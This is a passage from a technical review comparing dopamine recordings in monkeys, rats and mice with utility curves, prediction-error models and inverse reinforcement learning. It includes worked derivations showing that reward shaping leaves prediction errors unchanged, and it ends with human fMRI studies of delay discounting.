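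u(drink received) − expected utility of the gamble

The table works this out for a made-up curve of roughly the right shape.

| Gamble | Utility of each drink | Expected utility | Surprise in juice when the larger drink comes | Surprise in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0 or 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 ml | 0.06 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.20 or 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 ml | 0.20 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 0.78 or 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.15 ml | 0.11 |

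The surprise in utility is greatest for the middle gamble, where the curve is steepest. Economists call this steepness *marginal utility*, the utility that a little more of a good adds. Changing the zero point of utility would not change the last column, and changing the unit would multiply every entry by the same number, so the ratios between entries are meaningful.

Recordings from 52 dopamine neurons in one monkey and 31 in the other showed the same pattern. The larger drink in the middle gamble raised firing above baseline by 1.4 times the typical spread of the data. This effect size was 0.7 for the small gamble and 0.6 for the large one. Tested individually, 27 of the 83 neurons showed a significant difference.

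Two simpler explanations fail because the response rises and then falls from the small gamble to the large one. If extra juice were just harder to notice on top of a bigger drink, the small gamble would have produced the strongest response. The surprise also comes later with bigger drinks, since the monkey learns that it has won only when the juice keeps flowing, but this delay grows steadily across the gambles and so can't explain a rise followed by a fall. The evidence is less direct against a third explanation, that the neurons responded most to whatever lay in the middle of the range. When Stauffer and colleagues measured choices over a range of 0 to 0.5 ml, the curve only bent upward, like the lower part of the full curve, so at least the monkeys' preferences were not centered on the middle of the range.

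In a separate test, 37 other neurons responded to drinks of 12 sizes that arrived without warning. Since the monkeys expected almost nothing at any given moment, the prediction error was the utility of the drink. The later part of the response followed the utility curves closely, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97. However, the response could also have flattened for large drinks because the neurons were approaching their maximum firing rate. This limit is a less likely explanation for the gamble results, because the surprises there were small and equal in milliliters.

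The match holds only for positive errors, when the drink is larger than expected. When the smaller drink came, the drop in firing was not significantly related to the slope of the curve in either population, although it was in 14 individual neurons. Dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that their firing can't fall much, an asymmetry that Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) discuss in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that the firing range for positive errors is about five times as large as the range for negative ones. They also suggest that negative errors may follow a different utility curve, which their choice task did not measure.

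Dopamine neurons were identified by their slow firing, long electrical waveform, and typical response to unexpected reward. The last criterion favors cells that behave like prediction-error signals, though it does not favor cells that respond most to the middle gamble.

#### Learning a preference from the signal

Stauffer and colleagues also asked whether an animal could learn to prefer risk from such a signal. They used two gambles that both averaged 0.65 ml, one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml and the other between 0.1 and 1.2 ml. On the made-up curve, their expected utilities are 0.40 and 0.50. A simulated learner that received the recorded dopamine responses as rewards learned to value the riskier gamble more. The monkeys also preferred that gamble, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to its cue.

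The simulation shows that monkeys could learn this preference from the signal, but not that they did. Schultz, Stauffer and Lak (2017) call the signal a "utility prediction error" and add that activating dopamine neurons biases monkeys' choices. Even if the signal shapes choices, it may not measure how good the juice feels.

### One scale for flavor, risk and food

Both monkeys had similar utility curves, so the gamble experiment could not show whether the neurons follow each animal's own preferences. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014) provide better evidence in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*. Their six cues differed in flavor (blackcurrant, a second juice, or even odds of either) and in risk (a sure 0.45 ml, or even odds of 0.3 or 0.6 ml). The researchers measured the value of each cue as the amount of blackcurrant juice that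 the monkey would accept instead.

Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant. Monkey A was indifferent to risk at these amounts, and monkey B preferred it. Dopamine responses to the cues varied with flavor in both animals, but with risk only in monkey B. When Lak and colleagues offered monkey A a bigger gamble, between 0.1 and 1.2 ml, it preferred the gamble to a sure drink of the same average size. The five neurons tested with this gamble also responded more to it than to the sure drink. A neuron that responded only to the appearance of a risky cue would not have followed these preferences.

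In another experiment, monkey B chose between juice and a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut. The responses of 15 of 20 neurons rose significantly with the value of what the cue predicted, whether food or drink.

Lak and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that flavor, amount and risk influenced dopamine exactly as much as they influenced choice. In the juice experiment, the responses of about two thirds of the 77 neurons varied significantly with value. Value explained 27 to 28 percent of the variation in responses to the cues and 16 to 17 percent at the time of the drink. Much of the rest may be noise, but some of it could reflect things that did not affect the monkeys' choices.

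### Testing for prediction errors without assuming a reward function

These experiments compare dopamine with a utility curve on the assumption that dopamine signals prediction errors. Dean points out in *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1* that tests of this assumption usually depend on others. An experimenter typically picks reward values and a learning rule, computes the prediction errors and checks whether they correlate with dopamine activity. A poor correlation does not show which choice was wrong, and a good one might come from a rival signal such as salience, an event's tendency to grab attention.

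Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, avoided these choices by working out what every prediction-error signal must have in common. Let D(z, p) be the response when prize z comes from lottery p. The signal must meet three conditions, or axioms:

- If D(z, p) > D(w, p) for one lottery p, then D(z, q) > D(w, q) for any other lottery q that offers both prizes. A better prize produces a bigger response whatever the lottery.
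- If D(z, p) > D(z, q) for one prize z, then D(w, p) > D(w, q) for any other prize w that both lotteries offer. A prize produces a bigger response when it comes from a worse lottery.
- D(z, p) is the same for every prize when p gives that prize for certain. There is no error when there is no surprise.

With only two prizes, a signal meets all three conditions if and only if it is possible to assign a reward to each prize and a predicted reward to each lottery so that the signal rises with reward and falls with predicted reward. The experimenter doesn't have to know these numbers in advance. With more prizes, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

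The conditions rule out some rival explanations. Suppose people win or lose 5 dollars and a signal encodes only how surprising the outcome is. When the chance of winning is 25 percent, a win produces the larger response, but when it is 75 percent, a loss does. This violates the first condition. A signal that encodes reward itself responds more to a certain win than to a certain loss, which violates the third.

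*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes a test that Rutledge and colleagues published the same year, using these prizes and five probabilities of winning, from 0 to 1. They scanned 14 people with fMRI, dropped two who moved too much, and measured the blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum with dense dopamine input. The average signal met all three conditions. But it seemed to combine two signals with different timing and strength, and blood oxygen does not measure dopamine directly.

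Hart (2012), in *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release*, ran the test on dopamine release, measured chemically with electrodes in the same region in rats. One lever gave four food pellets three quarters of the time and one pellet otherwise, and the other lever reversed these odds. The levers gave 3.25 and 1.75 pellets on average, so four pellets were 0.75 more than expected from the first lever and 2.25 more than expected from the second. In another version, each lever always gave a fixed number of pellets, which allowed a test of the third condition. Dopamine release behaved as a prediction error should and reflected good and bad surprises on a similar scale. The weak response to disappointment in the monkeys may therefore come from a limit on firing rates that does not carry over to release, although Hart found that the balance between good and bad surprises depended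 on the task and the range of errors.

Hart also notes that pure noise can pass the test. It does not violate the first two conditions, because they apply only when responses differ, and it meets the third automatically. He therefore required responses to differ between prizes and between lotteries, in consistent directions. Even so, the evidence for the third condition is the absence of a detected difference, and a real difference is easy to miss with six usable electrodes in four rats.

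Researchers have since applied the conditions to other signals. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* reports that a magnetic signal from the human brain 320 milliseconds after the outcome met the conditions reasonably well. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (2026) applies them to bodily responses because different learning models can produce highly correlated prediction errors, so a good fit to any one model is hard to interpret.

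Passing the test supports the assumption behind the monkey experiments, but it does not reveal a utility curve. The response can be any rising function of reward, so the test can show that four pellets are more rewarding than one but not how much more. The test also does not show that the rewards and beliefs recovered from the signal are the ones that guide behavior, a question that Caplin and Dean leave open. In a study by Kool and colleagues (2013), people thought that gambles they had chosen were more likely to pay off than identical gambles imposed on them. Prediction-error signals in fMRI during the same task did not show this illusion, so the beliefs people expressed differed from those that fitted the brain signal.

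### Neurons with different expectations

So far the animal has had a single prediction for each gamble. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed, with recordings from mice, that each dopamine neuron reports errors against a prediction of its own. Some neurons respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and others do the opposite. If a neuron's prediction moves up and down in proportion to its responses, it settles where the two balance. For a neuron that weights good surprises three times as heavily, the prediction V for an even gamble settles at

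3 × (larger drink − V) = V − smaller drink

which is three quarters of the way from the smaller drink to the larger. Other neurons settle lower, and together they represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average. In 2025 Sousa and colleagues reported that mouse dopamine neurons also differ in how they respond to delay, so that a population can carry information about when a reward will come as well as how large it will be.

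This *distributional coding* could also explain some of the monkey results. The neuron just described predicts 0.925 ml for the gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml, but only 0.725 ml for the one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, although both average 0.65 ml. Its responses look risk-seeking even though it assigns the same value to every milliliter. If such neurons were common in the sample, stronger responses to the cue for the riskier gamble would not be evidence of a curved utility function.

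Distributional coding does not explain the unequal responses to equal surprises. The two drinks in each of the three gambles in that test were 0.3 ml apart, so this neuron's prediction would always be 0.075 ml below the larger drink. It would therefore respond equally to all three larger drinks, as would any other neuron of this kind. For the response to be stronger in the middle gamble, the neurons still have to treat some milliliters as worth more than others. The match with the utility curve would therefore remain under distributional coding, but the brain might not contain a single number that corresponds to a gamble's expected utility.

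### Errors or causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged the link itself, proposing that dopamine conveys what an animal has learned about which events cause meaningful outcomes such as rewards. In their model, called ANCCR, the animal looks back from a reward to find what came before it, whereas in the usual learning models it looks forward from a cue to the reward the cue predicts. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) explains that ANCCR compares how strongly the animal remembers a cue at the moment of reward with how strongly it remembers the cue in general, so a cue that is always present gets no credit for the reward.

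The animal can then turn what it has learned into a prediction. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) gives the formula, which is Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward)/p(cue)

If a cue appears 40 times in a session and comes before all 20 rewards, the backward-looking probability, p(cue | reward), is 1. Rewards are half as common as cues, so the chance that a reward follows the cue is 1 × 20/40, or 50 percent. The model also implies that animals should learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. In that paper's experiments, learning per reward rose in proportion to the time between rewards. A model that learns a fixed amount from each error does not predict this without further assumptions.

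Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the two accounts by giving mice extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less to the original cue, and the cue triggered less dopamine release. When another cue announced the extra rewards, neither licking nor dopamine release changed. Qian and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the causal model but fits prediction errors, as long as the learning model suitably represents the time between trials. Unannounced rewards make waiting itself more valuable, so the cue is a smaller improvement over waiting.

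In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that mice may treat cues that lead to the same reward as partly interchangeable. When every reward follows some cue, the general link between cues and reward survives and protects the original link. Rewards that come without a cue weaken both links. Both sides can now explain the result by adding an assumption about how mice represent the situation, much like the auxiliary assumptions Dean complained about. Measuring those representations separately in an experiment would be more informative than comparing the models' predictions again.

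Under the causal account, dopamine would signal how much an event matters for learning about causes, and researchers could no longer read its match with utility as a utility prediction error. In the monkey experiment, the causal links were equally reliable for all three gambles, because each gamble had its own cue, which the monkeys had seen thousands of times, and the odds were always even. Reliability therefore does not explain why the extra juice in the middle gamble produced the strongest response. The model would have to count some drinks as more meaningful than others, and that measure of meaning would have to follow the utility curve. Something in the monkey would then still reflect the curve inferred from its choices.

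## Rewards inferred from mouse movements compared with striatal dopamine

In the monkey experiments, the researchers chose the juices and could measure the amounts. An animal wandering around an empty box receives no such reward, so researchers have to infer how rewarding its movements are, if at all. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023) reports dopamine recordings from mice in this situation. Machine-learning researchers later inferred rewards from the same mice's movements and compared them with the dopamine recordings.

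### Dopamine in an empty arena

The mice explored a round, featureless arena in the dark for 30 minutes at a time, with no food and no task. A depth camera filmed them, and a program called MoSeq divided their movement into *syllables*, short recurring units such as a rear, a turn or a bout of grooming. The mice commonly used 37 syllables, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. In 14 mice, an optical fiber measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, which helps assemble movements into sequences.

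Dopamine typically dipped as one syllable ended and peaked during the next. The peaks were almost as large as those when mice found a piece of chocolate (2.1 against 2.4 in standardized units), although the chocolate figure comes from only ten responses. A classifier could not identify the syllable from the size or shape of its peak, and the same syllable sometimes came with a large peak and sometimes with a small one.

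The peaks were more informative about what the mouse did later. After a syllable with an unusually large peak, the mouse used that syllable more over the next few minutes, and its behavior became less predictable over the next few seconds. The first effect fits the idea that dopamine reinforces whatever movement it accompanies, but it was modest. When Markowitz and colleagues predicted syllable use from earlier dopamine, the predictions correlated at 0.20 with actual use, compared with 0.04 when they shifted the dopamine trace in time. In the dorsomedial striatum, about a millimeter closer to the midline, dopamine did not predict later syllable use.

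### Adding dopamine to a chosen syllable

To test whether dopamine causes the later increase, Markowitz and colleagues used 20 mice whose dopamine fibers contained a light-sensitive protein, so that blue light made them release dopamine. A computer recognized a target syllable as the mouse performed it and, three times out of four, delivered a quarter-second pulse of light. The researchers had adjusted the pulse to release about as much dopamine as a natural peak. They targeted six syllables in turn and ran the same procedure on 12 control mice without the protein.

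The mice began to use the target syllable more often, and continued to do so the next day without the light. Syllables that tended to come just before or after the target did not become more common. The light had no detectable effect on the movement in progress, but it changed how the mice performed the syllable later. The syllable became faster when the light came on only during the fastest quarter of performances, and slower when it came on only during the slowest quarter. Three-second trains of light made the mice speed up immediately, so researchers using stronger stimulation could easily have confused reinforcement with a direct effect on movement.

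Only nine of the 20 mice increased their use of the target syllables by more than every control mouse did. Natural dopamine partly explains which mice learned. Mice whose natural dopamine peaks influenced their later behavior more also learned more from the light (correlation 0.51), and syllables that normally came with more dopamine were easier to reinforce (correlation 0.32).

These results show that dopamine in this region changes which movements a mouse chooses, but not whether it acts as a reward or as a prediction error. Reward is an additive term in the prediction error, so adding an amount b to the error has the same effect on learning as adding b to the reward. Markowitz and colleagues also say that their experiments cannot formally distinguish the two.

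### A simulated agent rewarded by dopamine

Markowitz and colleagues then asked whether a standard learning rule, with dopamine in the place of reward, would produce sequences like those of the mice. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. The state was the current syllable and the action was the next one. After each step the agent updates its table:

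Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate and r is the height of the dopamine peak. The researchers kept the ten most common syllables, gave the agent the real sequences with their dopamine peaks, and compared the finished table with how often the mice went from each syllable to every other syllable.

An agent that learns from real sequences might pick up their structure even from meaningless dopamine values, because it updates common transitions more often. The informative comparison is therefore with agents given the same sequences with dopamine shuffled in time. The table learned from real dopamine resembled the mice's transitions more closely than those learned from shuffled dopamine. The match was closest when large dopamine peaks also made the agent's next choices briefly more random, as they seemed to do in the mice. Results were similar when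 the agent chose its own syllables and received dopamine values drawn from those recorded when the mice made the same choices.

In this model, treating dopamine as reward predicted new sequences better than treating it as a prediction error. Markowitz and colleagues warn that the comparison holds only for their formulation, and that other formulations that treat dopamine as a prediction error would also fit the data.

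### Inferring the reward from the sequences

Feiyang Wu, Ye Zhao and Anqi Wu of the Georgia Institute of Technology inferred reward from behavior instead in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They reasoned that if an agent rewarded by dopamine reproduces the mice's transitions, then IRL applied to those transitions should return something that resembles dopamine. They analyzed 159 sequences from the same data set, again with ten syllables as states and the next syllable as the action.

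Dopamine varies a great deal even when the same syllable follows the same predecessor. Wu, Zhao and Wu therefore estimate a whole distribution of rewards for each pair, where most IRL methods estimate one number. Standard methods compare average totals, and an average cannot distinguish a reward that is always 1 from one that is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Their method compares distributions of the *return*, the discounted total of rewards along a sequence. It looks for rewards under which, for every amount z, the mouse is no more likely than a simulated agent to end up with z or less. Violations of this condition add up to a penalty:

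penalty = ∫ max(0, F_mouse(z) − F_agent(z)) dz

where F(z) is the probability that the return is z or less. Suppose the mouse's return is always 1 and the agent's is 0 or 2 with equal chances. The averages are equal, but for every z between 1 and 2, the mouse is certain to have z or less while the agent has only a 50 percent chance of it. The penalty is therefore 0.5.

The program alternates between two steps. It adjusts the rewards to shrink the penalty without moving too far from a *prior*, an initial assumption about what rewards look like, and then it improves the agent's choices under the current rewards. The agent dislikes risk and, unless the paper states otherwise, judges an action by the average of the worst 5 percent of the action's possible returns. This assumption lets the method infer something about the spread of rewards from behavior. In a test on a small grid with two rewarding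 corners, one of them unreliable, a risk-averse agent went to the reliable corner in nine runs out of ten, and the method correctly inferred that the other corner's reward was more variable. But nobody knows a real mouse's attitude to risk. A mouse that rarely rears after grooming may find rearing at that point unreliable or just not very rewarding, and which of these the method infers depends partly on the attitude it assumes.

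Across mice and sequences, the average inferred reward for a pair of syllables had a correlation of around 0.3 with the average dopamine for that pair, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. The version with skewed reward distributions did better than those with symmetric distributions or single-number rewards. Its distributions also came closer to the recorded dopamine than those of Bayesian IRL, an older method that estimates a distribution but fits only the average return.

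#### How independent the match is

The researchers fitted the rewards to behavior alone, but they chose the skew-normal family of curves because earlier work had found that dopamine signals in rodents are skewed. The paper calls the signals left-skewed when it explains this choice and "often right-skewed and multimodal" when it describes the recordings. A skew-normal curve can skew either way, so the discrepancy need not harm the fit, but the curve has only one peak and cannot reproduce the multiple peaks in some recordings. Because knowledge of dopamine guided the choice, the skew-normal's advantage over a symmetric curve is weaker evidence than if the researchers had chosen it from the mice's behavior alone.

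The paper also states that it does not claim to recover a unique true reward. If a syllable never follows itself, ten syllables allow 90 transitions, each with its own reward. The probabilities of the nine syllables that can follow any given one must sum to 1, so behavior provides only eight independent numbers per syllable, or 80 in all. In the standard model of noisy choice, the ten undetermined numbers are the potentials of potential shaping, one for each syllable. Different potentials could raise or lower the correlation with dopamine, so the figure of 0.3 depends on both the mice and the method used to select one reward from those that fit the behavior equally well.

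The syllables may be partly an artifact, as Anqi Wu's group argues in a separate paper. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) points out that movement changes smoothly, that cutting it up creates artificial boundaries, and that a mouse can sniff while it walks. However, when Markowitz and colleagues applied light during only part of each target syllable, the mice repeated the whole syllable, which suggests that the brain treats it as a unit. A finer description of movement would still not make the reward unique. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the ambiguity from shaping remains when states and actions are continuous.

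### A derivation: shaping does not change prediction errors

Wu, Zhao and Wu compare inferred *reward* with striatal dopamine, which many neuroscientists take to signal a *prediction error*. If those neuroscientists are right, it follows from the definitions that researchers cannot use dopamine to choose among shaped rewards, at least once the animal has learned its values.

With the shaped reward r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), every path from s loses Φ(s), as described earlier, so the new value function is V′ = V − Φ. The new prediction error is then

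δ′ = r′ + γV′(s′) − V′(s)

= [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

= r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

In the corridor from the first section, where γ is 0.9, square A has a value of 0.9 under both the original and the shaped rewards, but square B's value is 1 under the original rewards and 0.5 under the shaped ones.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original error | Shaped error |
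|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Surprising outcomes do not distinguish the two reward schemes either. If the walker reaches the goal but does not receive the reward of 1, the error in the original scheme is 0 − 1 = −1. In the shaped scheme, the walker receives −0.5 when it expected 0.5, so the error is also −1.

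Skalse and colleagues' result about combining data, described earlier, requires two sources that are ambiguous in different ways. Here, a noisy agent's choices and its prediction errors are ambiguous in the same way, because shaping changes neither. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also proves this for the choices. If dopamine represented reward itself, a recording could distinguish the two schemes, because the step from A to B has a reward of 0 in one and 0.45 in the other.

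Errors during learning can be informative, but only if the experimenter knows the animal's starting values. Suppose a walker new to the corridor assigns a value of 0 to every place. Its first step from A to B produces an error of 0 under the original rewards and 0.45 under the shaped ones. But a walker with the original rewards and a starting value of 0.5 for B would also have an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one with the original rewards whose starting values include the potential. An experimenter might avoid this problem by using places or cues that are new to the animal. But mice have been rearing and grooming for weeks before they enter the arena, so no one knows the starting values of their syllables.

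### A derivation: mean prediction errors restate action frequencies

One might respond by computing the prediction errors that an inferred reward implies, and comparing those with dopamine. For *maximum-entropy IRL*, the most widely used family of methods, this makes the inferred reward redundant. These methods assume the noisy chooser described earlier, now with any number of actions:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

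where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, τ is the noise in the choice, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], with E the average over the states to which the action can lead. The matching value function is the *soft* value

V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

By this definition, the denominator of the first formula equals exp(V(s)/τ). Taking logarithms of both sides and multiplying by τ gives

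τ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The right-hand side is the average prediction error for the action, computed with soft values, and it equals the logarithm of how often the agent takes the action, times the constant τ. If a walker at B goes forward 73 percent of the time and τ is 1, the average soft error is −0.31 for going forward and −1.31 for staying, under every reward that fits the behavior. In the mouse model, the action is the next syllable, so there is only one possible next state and no averaging is needed. The predicted error for going from grooming to rearing is the logarithm of how often a grooming mouse rears next.

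Comparing dopamine with the inferred reward directly, as Wu, Zhao and Wu do, only partly avoids the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that a reward fits a given behavior exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where V can be any function of the state. The first term is action frequency. The other two are a shaping term, and behavior says nothing about them. An IRL program that returns a single reward must therefore have some rule for choosing V. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a least-squares criterion. Anything that the inferred reward adds to the log frequencies comes from this rule. If researchers fixed the rule in advance and it improved the match with dopamine, they would have learned something about the rule, and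 perhaps about the brain, but the extra information would not have come from the mice's behavior.

The derivation does not apply exactly to the distributional method, because that method adjusts returns for risk. But the method's agent also chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their risk-adjusted return, so behavior again determines only how the actions available in a state compare.

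A fair test should therefore compare how well an inferred reward and the log frequency of each transition predict dopamine. Wu, Zhao and Wu's comparison of their method with other kinds of IRL does not show this. The nearest available figures come from Markowitz and colleagues, who predicted each syllable's average dopamine from simple descriptions of behavior. Using how often the mouse used the syllable and how variable the next syllable was, they got a correlation of 0.22. Measures of movement such as speed gave 0.39, and everything combined gave 0.46. These figures are for whole syllables and the 0.3 is for pairs, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that simple descriptions with no reward in them could do about as well.

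Markowitz and colleagues also found no significant evidence that particular transitions were more likely than others to come with a large dopamine peak. Their test could have missed small differences in average dopamine. Still, the result raises the possibility that much of the 0.3 comes from differences between syllables, regardless of what came before them.

### Mapping spikes to an inferred reward

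An earlier paper, *NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022), used IRL to connect rats' behavior with the spikes of single neurons. The rats had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration on the paw, then let go within 0.6 seconds to earn sugar water. The researchers divided each trial into 0.2-second steps, and at each step the rat could keep holding the lever or release it. They recorded 30 neurons in one rat and 33 in another, in a part of the motor cortex that helps plan forelimb movements.

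They first computed a reward for each action from the logarithm of how often the rat took it. A simulated rat with this reward released the lever at exactly the same times as the real one. The method guarantees this match for any pattern of releases, although the paper presents it as a check that the reward is correct. Next, they trained a neural network to estimate the reward from the spikes and the time elapsed, and used the estimates to predict when the rat would release the lever on new trials. The predicted step was correct on 36 percent of trials for one rat and 44 percent for the other. A network that predicted the action directly from the same information was correct on 21 and 34 percent.

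Kalweit and colleagues also simulated silencing neurons that project to a second motor area. Silencing 60 percent of them around the time of the release slowed the simulated reactions, while silencing them during the hold had no significant effect. Four other rats showed the same pattern when the researchers inhibited this pathway with light, but the direct methods did not reproduce the pattern.

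Reward was thus a useful intermediate step for decoding, probably because computing values links each moment to later ones, whereas the direct methods treat each time step separately. It is much less clear that the neurons represent reward, although the paper describes its first step as inferring the "true underlying" reward. The researchers built the reward from how often the mice let go, so neurons that prepare the paw to let go would predict it well even if they carried no information about how good letting go is.

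### Prediction errors about actions

How often an animal takes an action may affect dopamine release for a reason unrelated to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found dopamine release that depends on how predictable an action is. An *action prediction error* is the difference between the action an animal takes and the extent to which that action was predicted in that situation. It teaches the animal to repeat what it has done before, as in forming a habit, whereas a reward prediction error teaches it to repeat actions that led to reward.

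The mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and went to a port on one side if the tones were mostly low and on the other if they were mostly high. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward as a reward prediction error should. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere and barely responded to the outcome. This movement response shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and changes in speed or turning did not fully explain the decrease. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the same movement grew. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the response.

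Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum during the choice biased the mice's later choices, but the same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect in either region. Reinforcement by light, such as Markowitz and colleagues observed, is therefore not enough to show that the dopamine involved carries value.

Action prediction error and soft reward prediction error can both depend on how often an action is taken, but in opposite directions. If a walker goes forward 73 percent of the time and otherwise stays, its action prediction error is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 for going forward and 0.73 for staying, so the rare action has the larger error. Its soft reward prediction error is −0.31 for going forward and −1.31 for staying, which is higher for the common action. Whether dopamine rises or falls with action frequency could therefore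 help to distinguish the two accounts.

In the exploring mice, syllables with more dopamine were more common, which does not look like an action prediction error. Markowitz and colleagues still list such errors as one possible explanation of their peaks, because dopamine was related to how predictable the *next* syllable would be. A simple action prediction error would require dopamine to be related to how predictable the current syllable had been, given the one before, and it was not. The two groups also recorded in different places. When Greenstreet and colleagues moved their fiber slightly forward, into the back of the dorsolateral striatum, they found responses to reward.

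The peaks may also reflect surprise about sensations. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one neutral cue follows another, before either was linked to reward. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting these cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. A mouse exploring in the dark constantly touches and smells things it did not quite expect, and Markowitz and colleagues list such prediction errors as a possible explanation. If these surprises reinforce the movements that lead to them, IRL would assign those movements a high reward. The inferred reward could then correlate with dopamine even though the dopamine signal reflected how unexpected a sensation was, not how good it was.

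## Human brain imaging of choices about delayed money and simulated driving

Researchers who study reward in healthy people mostly use fMRI. They compare its BOLD signal with a model of behavior, a method called *model-based fMRI*, and have applied it to learning, gambling, generosity and, more recently, driving.

### From choices to a brain map

Researchers first fit a model to each person's choices by finding the parameter values that make those choices most likely. They then use the fitted model to compute a hidden quantity, such as the value of an offer, for each moment of the experiment.

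Next they allow for the slowness of blood flow. *Estimating neural response functions from fMRI* describes the usual practice, which is to treat each event as an instantaneous pulse or a short block and *convolve* it with an assumed blood-flow response. This replaces each pulse with a slow bump of proportional height and adds the bumps where they overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a pulse of 1 raises the BOLD signal by 0.5 after three seconds, 1 after five seconds and 0.5 after seven seconds. If an offer worth 20 appears at time zero and an offer worth 40 appears two seconds later, the predicted signal is 10 at three seconds, 40 at five, 50 at seven and 20 at nine.

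Finally, they run a regression for each small cube of the scan:

BOLD = β × predicted signal + other influences + noise

Here β measures how strongly the BOLD signal follows the prediction. The other influences usually include head movements and the timing of events. If β reliably differs from zero across participants, researchers conclude that activity at that location in the brain follows the model's quantity.

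### Money now or later

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, asked people to choose between 20 dollars immediately and a larger amount after a delay of between six hours and 180 days. A common model of such choices is

subjective value = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k is the person's *discount rate*. Impatient people have a high k. Someone who is indifferent between 20 dollars now and 40 dollars in 30 days must have 40/(1 + 30k) = 20, so their k is 1/30, or about 0.033 per day.

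The table gives the subjective value of three made-up offers for a patient person and an impatient one.

| Offer | Patient person (k = 0.005) | Impatient person (k = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| $25 in 2 days | $24.75 | $22.73 |
| $40 in 30 days | $34.78 | $16.00 |
| $60 in 90 days | $41.38 | $10.91 |

The patient person should prefer each of these offers to 20 dollars now, while the impatient person should wait only for the 25 dollars. They also rank the offers in opposite orders, so a brain signal that tracks subjective value should rise from the first offer to the third in the patient person and fall in the impatient one. A signal that tracks the amount of money would rise in both.

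Kable and Glimcher scanned ten people who had each already made choices in two sessions outside the scanner. Discount rates differed widely between people but were fairly stable from one session to the next. The BOLD signal followed subjective value in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and the posterior cingulate cortex (further back along the midline). Kable and Glimcher then found the discount rate that best fitted each person's BOLD signal, without using the choices. These neural rates were close to those estimated from the same people's choices.

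This result is the human counterpart of the exchange rates in monkeys' OFC neurons, since nothing on the screen shows how much a particular person minds waiting. It also counts against a proposal that these regions respond mainly to immediate rewards. If they did, the BOLD signal would have fallen more steeply with delay than the value implied by the person's choices.

The immediate offer was always 20 dollars, so the delayed offer's advantage over it was always 20 dollars less than the delayed offer's value, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* examined relative value directly, as the value of the chosen option minus the value of the rejected one. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, rose with this difference in choices about both delay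 and risk. People decide faster when one option is clearly better, but the result held after the researchers corrected for response time.

### When wrong parameters fit almost as well

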